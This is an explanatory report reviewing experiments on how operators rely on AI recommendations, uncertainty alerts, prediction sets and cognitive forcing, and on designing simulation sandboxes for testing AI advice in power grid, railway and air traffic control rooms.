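Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 paid online workers to predict from eight facts whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants first answered alone, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

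When participants couldn't see the AI's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With the score, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, but they measured what people did, so the result is evidence about reliance.

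Final accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, including the lowest. People who rejected a doubtful answer usually had no better answer of their own. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already.

Rejecting an AI's low-confidence advice improves decisions only if the operator is more likely than the AI to be right in those cases. Suppose half of an AI's recommendations have low confidence and are right 55% of the time, while the other half are right 95% of the time. An operator who always follows the AI is right 75% of the time. An operator who rejects the low-confidence half and is right in 52% of those cases is right 73.5% of the time overall. If that operator knows something the AI does not, such as a protest near a substation, and is right in 70% of the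 low-confidence cases, the overall figure rises to 82.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status from it in half of the conditions and telling participants so. This made no difference, but the advantage was tiny because the AI lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without that fact. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of eight conditions, and could easily have missed a modest gain. A follow-up with nine more people replaced the confidence score with a chart of how each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. These participants relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels, as did those given no extra information.

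*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested a line of text that stated the AI's confidence only when that confidence was low, which is closer to an alert than a score beside every recommendation. Its 199 participants were crowdworkers who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. People who saw the line did not differ significantly on any measure from people who saw the same suggestions and explanations without it. The line did not interrupt anyone or offer another way to check the suggestion, so a more forceful alert might do better.

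### Doubt in words

An assistant built on a large language model can also express doubt in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini gave to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. All three models are now long out of date.

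The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

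In a second experiment, the answers opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates of the chance that the AI was right were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But participants' own answers were no more accurate on the exam questions, the only ones they also answered themselves. Across the exam experiments, they kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. As in the income task, people did not know enough to make use of the warning.

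The words matched the confidence because of how the researchers selected cases, and a language model that chooses its own words may not achieve that match. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that newer models order phrases of likelihood much as people do but assign them inflated probabilities, and that larger models do not reliably fix this. The study did not test readers, but its results suggest basing the wording in a control room on a measured score instead of letting the model choose it.

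### Prediction sets

The conformal method that turns a forecast into a range can also replace a single suggestion with a list of options. The list includes every option whose score passes the threshold, so it gets longer as the AI's uncertainty increases. With a 95% target, the list contains the right option in 95% of cases on average.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid online participants, 50 in each of nine groups. Participants named an object that flashed for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw a list of three options, and one saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

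People were most accurate with the conformal lists in all three tasks. Accuracy improved by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with no help, a large effect, and by 0.4 to 0.7 compared with lists of three. In the emotion task, this meant 59.1% correct answers instead of 55.4%. The conformal lists did not consistently make people faster.

Participants also relied on the lists in line with their stated accuracy. In the emotion task, participants knew that the list contained the right answer 92% of the time, and they chose from it 92% of the time. The group given lists of three options chose from them 94% of the time.

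However, the AI's top choice in the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, so people with conformal lists did worse than the AI alone. The same happened in the name task. One likely reason is that the lists did not show which option the AI ranked highest. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that theory does not define how a person should best use such a list. For example, an AI could present the same three remedies whether it gave them probabilities of 90, 4 and 3% or 33, 32 and 32%, although an operator should treat these two cases very differently.

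The lists helped most when they contained only one option. This finding was exploratory, but it resembles Zhang and colleagues' result that scores changed behaviour mainly when confidence was high. Both displays seem to work largely by showing people when they can follow the AI. An uncertainty alert appears only when confidence is low, so operators must infer high confidence from its absence. The benefits of a constant display may therefore not carry over to alerts.

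Whether people may choose something outside the AI's list also affects how well they do. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants who sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI, an image classifier designed in 2014, was right 84.8% of the time. Across all the useful threshold settings, participants who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also pick "Other" and name any category.

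Restricting a person's choices to a list can also do harm, because the list may leave out an answer that they would have found alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a way to limit how often this happens. Data from its two studies with people show that a stricter limit on harm reduces accuracy somewhat.

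Requiring power grid operators to choose from a list would be hard to justify. The participants saw images similar to those used to set the threshold, but a storm can create a situation unlike any in the calibration data. The list could then exclude the right remedy just when the operator's own knowledge is most valuable.

Cresswell and colleagues also tested choices among labels and left forecasts over time to future work. The hydrogen tool from the previous section displays ranges around a forecast. Flehmig and colleagues write that these ranges let operators judge how reliable each forecast is, but their accuracy figures measure the forecasts, not what operators do with them.

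### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it. Cognitive forcing designs are meant to prevent this by making people think before accepting the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in the meal task. One hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button, one made participants decide first and then let them revise, and one delayed the suggestion by 30 seconds. The table compares these with designs that showed the suggestion at once.

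| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still found the right ingredient far less often than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. That trade-off could still be worthwhile on a grid, where over-reliance can do more harm than rejecting good advice.

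Participants' opinions did not reliably indicate which design protected them from the AI's errors. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among those who enjoy it less, the change from 3% to 6% was not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about violence risk, particularly among people who enjoy demanding thinking less.

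Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants (about 27, judging by the statistics) answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate in the test as it had been before, they would have done much better by copying it. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

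Making an AI's answers easy to check may help operators more than forcing them to stop and think. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For some questions, grid operators can already check answers in their simulators with relatively little effort. A forced wait of 30 seconds would take up a quarter of the time for a two-minute decision.

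### Human–AI pairs against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Effects are given as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse by 0.27.

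Human-AI pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in one experiment. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. In sorting bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and the two together reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

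Showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well human-AI pairs performed compared with people alone, or with the better of the person and the AI. The analysis compared different experiments, and those that showed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which weakens the evidence. Confidence displays could also have helped in some tasks and hurt in others, leaving the average unchanged. Still, the result is consistent with the trials in which confidence scores changed how much people relied on the AI without improving their decisions.

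Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Gains over people alone were larger when explanations were provided, which had made no significant difference in 2024, and when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. These comparisons between experiments were exploratory and cannot show what caused the gains. Zinsli and colleagues' method of defining the human's role before designing the screens is one way to plan how to divide the work.

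A human-AI pair should be compared with whatever could replace it. If the AI cannot legally run the grid alone, that means an operator without AI, and the pairs did well in that comparison. But both analyses found signs that published studies may exaggerate this benefit. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments with crowdworkers may underestimate what trained operators could gain.

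### Complying with alerts and relying on silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act while none appears. Reliance in this sense is narrower than following advice in general, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer term.

Operators' readiness to act on alerts (compliance) should depend on the share of alerts that are right, and their trust in silence (reliance) on the share of silences that are right. These shares can differ greatly. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used an automated threat detector with an overall reliability of 62%. In 100 cases, it flagged 8 of 10 threats and raised 36 false alarms. Only 8 of its 44 alerts (18%) were right, compared with 54 of its 56 silences (96%). A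 sensible user would check its alerts before acting on them and worry much less when it was silent.

The same paper cites earlier research suggesting that an aid needs to be about 70% reliable to be useful, and that less reliable aids harm performance. A single reliability figure is of little use for judging uncertainty alerts. In the previous section's example, the system gave the right signal for about 180 of 200 recommendations, so it was 90% reliable, even though 84% of its alerts were false.

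In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a cursor on target while an imperfect aid monitored for system failures. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. As expected, misses reduced only the students' reliance on the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both that reliance and compliance with alerts, though in theory they should reduce only compliance. After many false alarms, people may conclude that the whole system is poor and stop trusting its silence too.

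Other experiments found a clearer difference between the effects of false alarms and misses. In simulated drone missions with unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on participants' other tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked as they flew a simulated drone with no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the theory that the two kinds of error affect different responses. A user who cannot rely on an aid to report every failure has to keep watching the gauges, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

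Alert systems can also harm performance by missing real problems. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the system became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied less but did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can sometimes justify more false alerts to avoid misses. Pilots can often check a traffic warning by looking at the display. An alert about an AI's advice may take longer to investigate, and each false alert would then waste more of the operator's time.

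Designers can also give alerts several levels, so that a probable error looks more urgent than a possible one. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested these likelihood alarms with people who tracked a target while monitoring a set of numbers. They found that the levels could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, however, three levels worked no better than two.

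Much research on supervising robots and vehicles focuses on trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) used data from people who steered four simulated drones while a detector that was 70, 80 or 90% reliable looked for threats. After each trial, participants rated their trust and the detector's reliability. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), participants faced eight situations that could require taking over from an automated car. For one group all eight requests were genuine, for another four were false alarms, and for a third the car failed to warn four times. The study aimed to produce different levels of trust and predict them from bodily signals. Such predictions could help designers notice when people are losing trust in alerts, but they do not show whether a supervisor takes over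 at the right time.

### Does silence mean that the advice is safe?

If an alert detects errors better than chance, silence does make an error less likely. It can still be harmful if operators respond by checking less. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that trigger an alert, r the share of those that the operator then corrects, and k the share of the remaining errors that the operator catches without an alert. The operator corrects

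d × r + (1 − d) × k

of all errors. Suppose an operator with no alert system catches half of them. A new system flags 60% of errors, and the operator corrects 70% of those. If the operator keeps checking silent recommendations as carefully as before, the total rises from 50% to 62%. If k falls from 50% to 10%, the total drops to 46%, and the operator is worse off than without alerts. The break-even value of k is 20%.

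Something like this may have happened in breast cancer screening. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses how people who depend on a computer aid can fail to react to a problem. In an experiment that Alberdi's group published in 2004, 20 professional film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with a program that marked suspicious areas, and 19 others examined the same sets without it. The readers with the program detected fewer of the cancers, and the gap was largest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly.

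The program is old, and the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They also deliberately included an unusually high share of cancers on which the program had failed, so the experiment does not show that the program made ordinary screening worse. But it shows that professionals can be misled when a program fails to flag a problem, which matters because most of the experiments on AI confidence used crowdworkers.

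The monitor can also give no alert because it missed a mistake the agent makes consistently, its threshold is out of date or it has used up its attention budget. An interface could reveal some of these cases by showing whether the monitor is running, whether the current situation resembles its calibration data and whether it has any budget left. Operators could then distinguish "no alert available" from "no problem detected". Errors that the monitor cannot detect would still appear safe, so a trial should include wrong recommendations that trigger no alert and measure how many of them operators catch.

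### What happens after the first day?

People may pay close attention to an alert at first, but much less after a month of false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

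They separate the immediate effect, how much the tool helps someone using it for the first time, from the habituation effect, how much that benefit changes with repeated use. The total effect is their sum. If an alert at first raises the share of correct decisions by 4 percentage points and habituation lowers it by 5, the total effect is a loss of 1 point, but a short trial would show only the initial gain. They also define a skilling effect, the difference in performance between people who have just lost the tool after long use and people who never had it. A negative value would be direct evidence of the skill loss that Bainbridge described.

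Many trials randomise single decisions, so the same person sometimes has the tool and sometimes does not. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if people change with experience, because habits formed with the tool carry over to decisions without it. They propose randomising people instead, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times.

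The experiments on confidence scores and verbal doubt each gave participants 40 questions, and the meal task had 24 that counted. An operator who sees 200 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, as assumed in the alert example, would see 40 in less than two and a half hours.

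## How does an exploration sandbox for AI advice work?

An operator who learns that a recommendation is doubtful still has to find a better option. The crowdworkers in the income experiment usually could not do this. An exploration sandbox lets the operator test the recommendation and an alternative on the same simulated copy of the network and compare the results.

An exploration sandbox, which is software for operators, is different from a regulatory sandbox under the European Union's AI Act. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a developer can test a new AI system for a limited time, with guidance from a public authority, before putting it on the market.

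### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox starts from a snapshot, a copy of the network's state at one moment. For a power grid, the snapshot contains the measurements and the position of every breaker. Mussi and colleagues list other things a grid operator needs to know, including forecasts, planned maintenance and how long a switch must wait before it can operate again. If the snapshot leaves out these waiting times, the operator may test an action that the real grid cannot yet carry out. The snapshot should also include colleagues' orders that have not yet taken effect.

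A simulator then works out what happens next. For a grid, it calculates the flow on every line at each time step by solving equations based on production, demand and connections.

The sandbox also needs the same version of the AI agent, with the same settings, as the control room. The simulator alone can show the effects of one proposed action, but operators need the agent to find out what it would recommend next or in a different situation.

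A barrier prevents any command in the sandbox from reaching the real network. In the safest design, the sandbox receives data over a one-way link and cannot send commands. The operator must then enter the chosen action again in the live system, which takes time and allows typing errors. A faster but less safe design sends the action to the live system as a draft for the operator to confirm.

The barrier should also apply to learning. Mussi and colleagues want their grid assistant to learn continuously from the operator's feedback, but an operator who tries a terrible action in the sandbox out of curiosity should not teach the assistant to recommend it.

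Finally, a display compares the outcomes. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* (2025) describes a simple version that air traffic controllers already have. The controller enters a possible instruction to an aircraft, such as a new altitude, and chooses whether to execute it or only test it, for example with the left or right mouse button. In a test, the software creates a temporary flight path and checks it for conflicts with other aircraft. The screen shows the actual and hypothetical situations together, and the controller can accept or reject the change with one click.

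### Comparing actions before a live decision

Suppose it is 13:57, and the congested line from the earlier examples will trip at 14:20. The AI recommends switching at substation A, which would send some of the power along a line to the north. The operator is considering redispatch instead. The sandbox copies the current state of the grid and simulates both options until 15:00. The operator knows of a protest near the northern line, so the sandbox simulates both options again with that line out of service. The results below are invented.

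| Result at 15:00 | Switching (the AI's proposal) | Redispatch (the operator's alternative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load on the congested line | 88% | 90% |
| Load on the northern line | 93% | 30% |
| Load on the congested line if the northern line fails | 116% | 99% |
| Extra cost | Almost none | €9,000 |

Switching looks better in the first test because it relieves the overload and costs almost nothing, but the second test shows that it leaves the grid dependent on the northern line. The operator could still choose switching if a quick remedy would be available after a failure, and could use the sandbox to look for one. The AI may have no information about the protest, but the operator can use the sandbox to combine their own knowledge of it with the AI's proposal.

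The comparison is fair only if the sandbox applies each action when it would really take effect. As before, switching takes three minutes and redispatch fifteen. If the sandbox applied both actions immediately, redispatch would look like a good choice at 14:10, although the real line would trip before the power plants responded.

The operator also has to stop testing in time to act, and must decide on redispatch by 14:05. With eight minutes left, if entering the order takes one minute and each comparison takes two, there is time for three comparisons. If the recommendation arrives at 14:03 instead, there is no time for a comparison that includes redispatch, but there is time for six tests of switching. A countdown beside each option would show the time left, and the sandbox could mark redispatch as unavailable at 14:05.

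Automatic tests can save some of those minutes. The *Simulator* page in the manual for Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind RTE's competitions, gives code that applies an action, then removes each line in turn and checks for overloads. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* gives code that raises demand and production in steps of about 1%, up to 10%, and selects the action that withstands the largest increase. An operator could start such tests with one click and read only the worst result.

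An operator cannot test every option. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tasks for grid agents, calculate that a substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer allows 55 switching actions. Some larger substations allow more than 65,000. The AI is therefore still useful for proposing a short list, and the sandbox is best suited to comparing the options on it.

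Time limits differ between networks and tasks. According to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, tools that check current instructions cover at most the next five to eight minutes, while planning tools cover up to 20 or 30 minutes. A test with Probe can take a few seconds, which may be too long for controllers who switch quickly between tasks. Air traffic supervisors who reorganise sectors an hour or two in advance can compare several plans. Train dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident, but sometimes a few hours to deal with a temporary obstruction.

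### Probing the AI and training between shifts

When operators have more time, they can use a sandbox to find out where the AI fails. They let the agent run and change the conditions around it, instead of testing one action. They might increase the wind, remove a line or delay a train, and note when the agent's recommendations become poor.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox of this kind for air traffic control. It covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre and uses more than 20 million recorded flights and a live data feed. A user selects one or more of the airspace's 32 sectors to simulate. An AI agent controls the aircraft there, while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded or live paths. Human controllers can take over neighbouring sectors, and qualified controllers can assess the agent on a display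 that resembles their usual one.

This simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so an hour of traffic can take as little as 18 seconds. That speed matters because a reliable test needs many scenarios. An agent that handles 30 storms without failing could still fail in almost 10% of storms, since an agent with that failure rate would pass all 30 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 storms without a failure. At full speed, 300 one-hour scenarios would take 90 minutes, too long for a live decision, so they would run overnight and the operator would study the failures afterwards.

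In training after or between shifts, the operator can load a snapshot from last week's overload, choose a remedy before seeing the AI's proposal, and pause to work out why the two differ. The outcome of the action taken at the time is known, but the outcomes of all the alternatives are simulated.

Some of the software for an exploration sandbox already exists. *Position paper on AI* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes InteractiveAI, a platform on which a person can play live grid scenarios with an AI agent's help and choose from its recommendations. Grid2Op has a companion program, grid2viz, that shows how an agent performed across a set of scenarios and compares it with another agent.

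### Functions proposed for learning

Hamouche and colleagues propose several sandbox functions to help operators learn. The requirements in the table's last column are inferred from their descriptions.

| Function | What the operator does | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision A versus B | Tests two decisions and compares their effects on key figures | A simulator |
| What-if mode | Changes network parameters to see how different strategies would turn out | A simulator with adjustable limits and forecasts |
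| Safe exploration mode | Practises new ways of spotting trouble in the network | Realistic scenarios on a familiar display |
| Cue-sensitivity explorer | Changes the weight of a cue and watches how the AI's interpretation changes | An AI model with adjustable weights |
| Simulator for contrary interpretations | Tests rival explanations of the network's behaviour against past outcomes | An archive of past cases |

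These functions train different skills. Suppose the load on a line rises and the AI attributes this to coastal wind, while the operator suspects a faulty meter. The operator could use the simulator for contrary interpretations to check which explanation better fits similar past cases, something that comparing two remedies would not show. If both fit, the operator at least knows to look for more evidence.

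Adjustable cue weights are harder to provide. A neural network usually has no single setting for "wind", because information about wind passes through many connections. Changing them would also produce a different agent from the one in the control room. Designers could instead let the operator change the wind forecast and see whether the recommendation changes, which would test the agent the operator works with.

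### Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky

AI4REALNET uses an open simulator for each of its three networks. All three began as research tools, and each leaves out details that could matter to an operator.

Grid2Op models power flows, line limits, how fast power plants can change their output, and how long an operator must wait before switching the same line again. In RL2Grid, it advances in five-minute steps and disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. RL2Grid's largest grid has 118 substations, while real operators may manage thousands of connection points. The demand and production data are realistic but synthetic.

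Marchesini and colleagues, who include engineers from several grid companies, also list simplifications in Grid2Op's model of the grid. It lets agents connect equipment within a substation in ways that real operators cannot, and it simplifies the special transformers that steer power between lines. Five-minute steps are also too coarse to capture the three-minute switching action in the example above.

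Even within Grid2Op, tools differ in what they simulate. The Simulator tool is convenient for stress tests because users can choose their own levels of demand and production. However, it ignores the waiting time between switching actions, so it can accept an action that is not yet possible, and it never disconnects an overloaded line. Two other tools follow forecasts over time.

Flatland represents a railway as a grid of square cells. *Flatland-RL* (2020) describes the original version, in which each cell can hold only one train and every train takes one action per time step. Users can create delays by making trains break down temporarily. According to Flatland's *Environment*, newer versions add variable speeds, timetables with several stops, and bridges where one train passes over another.

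The basic version leaves out some of the rules that keep trains apart. One is flank protection, which prevents a vehicle on a side track from running into a passing train. Another prevents dispatchers from setting two conflicting routes at once. Egli's *flatland_railway_extension* can model both by letting a train reserve several pieces of track. It also adds acceleration, braking and minimum gaps between trains. Without such rules, a rerouting plan might look quick in the sandbox even though the real railway's signalling system would not allow it.

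BlueSky, developed mainly at Delft University of Technology, simulates aircraft on a radar-like display. It includes airports, waypoints and models of how different aircraft fly, and Hoekstra's 2025 slides on it also list wind and turbulence. Users control the traffic with short text commands. *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project* (Hoekstra and Ellerbroek, 2016) describes the main difficulty as getting data on aircraft performance, much of which manufacturers keep secret. The developers estimated it from public specifications and from the positions that aircraft broadcast, but fuel consumption was among the hardest figures to derive. A supervisor who compares two routes by fuel use should therefore treat small differences with caution. A supervisor considering merging two sectors would also need an estimate of the controller's workload, which depends on more than the number of aircraft.

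### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can be wrong because its model is too simple or because its inputs are inaccurate. According to Grid2Op's manual, poor forecasts will most likely give no useful information. In air traffic, the ground system may not have an aircraft's exact weight or the time when its pilot will begin to climb. Pepper and colleagues argue that a simulator that always produces the same path is inadequate, partly because an agent can learn those paths and then do badly in real traffic. Their simulator draws climb rates and speeds from a model trained on recorded flights. It also gives the agent only the forecast wind, while a hidden "true" wind moves the aircraft.

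Grid operators could use the same idea by running each option with twenty plausible wind forecasts instead of one. They should use the same twenty for both options, so that a forecast that is too low affects both results and much of the error may cancel out in the comparison. The error does not cancel out when the operator checks whether a line will stay below its limit, so the sandbox should also show how far its past predictions were from the measured loads. If it is usually off by 4 percentage points, a line with a predicted load of 99% could exceed its limit.

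Engineers can also test the AI in shadow mode, where it receives live data and makes proposals but controls nothing. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) reports plans for such a trial in the project behind the UK airspace simulator. SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* describes tests of controller tools, including what-if checks, and these tests have already involved a shadow-mode trial. Shadow mode avoids the errors of simulated traffic, but engineers still need a simulator to see what would have happened if a controller had followed the AI's proposal.

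### When the AI and the simulator share a blind spot

A sandbox can give false reassurance if the AI already uses the same simulator. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a group of grid agents that simulate possible actions before choosing one. If the operator then tests the recommended action in that simulator with the same forecast, they repeat a test it has already passed, so it will almost always pass again, even when the simulator is wrong. After seeing a hundred successful tests, an operator may trust the AI more without having learned anything new about its errors.

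Using a second simulator makes the test more independent. AI4REALNET's *grid2op-scenario*, a collection of test data, suggests training agents on a fast, light simulator and evaluating them on a slower one that models the grid more precisely. It also includes versions of its scenarios with noise added to the agent's observations.

Two simulators can still produce the same wrong answer if both use the same wind forecast. The operator therefore also needs to change the inputs, for example by using another weather service's forecast or removing a line that the AI treats as safe. Changing inputs takes more effort than pressing "test", so the sandbox should offer it as a standard option.

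### Old snapshots and rare events

A snapshot can go out of date within minutes. In the example, the comparison at 13:57 may no longer be valid at 14:03 if the wind has picked up or a colleague has switched another line. The display should show the snapshot's age and compare the simulated loads with the live ones. If they differ by more than a set amount, it should mark the results as out of date. Before the operator confirms an action, the sandbox can also run it once more from a fresh snapshot. Refreshing the snapshot continuously during a test could make the two options start from different states.

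Even with perfect data, it would still be uncertain when the operator will act. SKYbrary gives this as a reason not to use Probe where a mile or two separates a safe situation from a dangerous one, since the aircraft keeps moving while the controller decides.

Recorded data also contain few of the events that operators most need to practise, but engineers can create more of them. Grid2Op has an opponent that disconnects power lines, Flatland includes train breakdowns, and the simulated pilots in the UK airspace model can misunderstand instructions. The UK project can also use large language models to generate training scenarios. Pepper and colleagues do not yet model radio failures or aircraft entering the airspace without permission, which they leave to future work.

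Adding rare events to the sandbox changes how reliable the AI appears. Suppose the AI fails in 20% of storms and 1% of calm periods. If half of the sandbox scenarios are storms, it fails in 10.5% of them. If storms make up 2% of real operation, it fails in about 1.4% of real situations. Operators who have practised mainly on storms may therefore reject good advice in calm periods. The sandbox can reduce this risk by showing the failure rate for each type of situation and how often that type occurs in real operation.

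### Confusing the simulation with the real network

A sandbox that looks like the live screen is easier to use but also easier to mistake for it. An operator who thinks the live screen is the sandbox may carry out an experiment on the real grid. The barrier can't prevent this, because the command never passes through the sandbox. An operator may also make the opposite mistake, choosing switching in the sandbox at 14:10 and believing that the order has gone out. The barrier keeps the order from reaching the grid, as intended, so the line trips at 14:20.

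Designers can give the sandbox a different background colour, a permanent label and, where there is space, its own screen. Operators notice these cues less as they get used to them, so the procedure for sending an order should differ too. A live order could require a confirmation that names the substation and shows its current load, and the live screen could display "no order sent" beside the overload until the operator sends one. SKYbrary lists having to enter a change twice, once to test it and once to confirm it, among Probe's drawbacks. In a control room where the main danger is a mistaken command, the extra step may be worth the few seconds it takes.

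## Does testing an AI system in a sandbox help operators judge it?

Suppose an AI assistant often gives poor switching advice when two lines near a substation are out for maintenance. Trying out the assistant in a sandbox on quiet afternoons can prevent a mistake only if the operator comes across this weakness, remembers it months later, recognizes the situation on a busy shift, and then checks or rejects the advice. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, all four succeed only 24% of the time.

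No experiment seems to have followed operators through all four steps. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly with students and crowdworkers, and they usually chose which failures to show participants instead of letting them find failures on their own.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. They also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

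The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it did not respond to two of the ten faults in training. These students had to log every fault and received feedback on their logs, so they could not overlook the failures. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to react before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 18% (two people) of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the failure rates were similar, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the second had learned in training. On a power grid, that first miss could cause a blackout, so it is better for operators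 to experience it in training.

The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. For the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more when the aid gave no alert. A sandbox that shows operators only bad recommendations would therefore probably not prepare them for a missing uncertainty alert, so they would need to practise with both.

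Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But checking was not always enough. About a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong.

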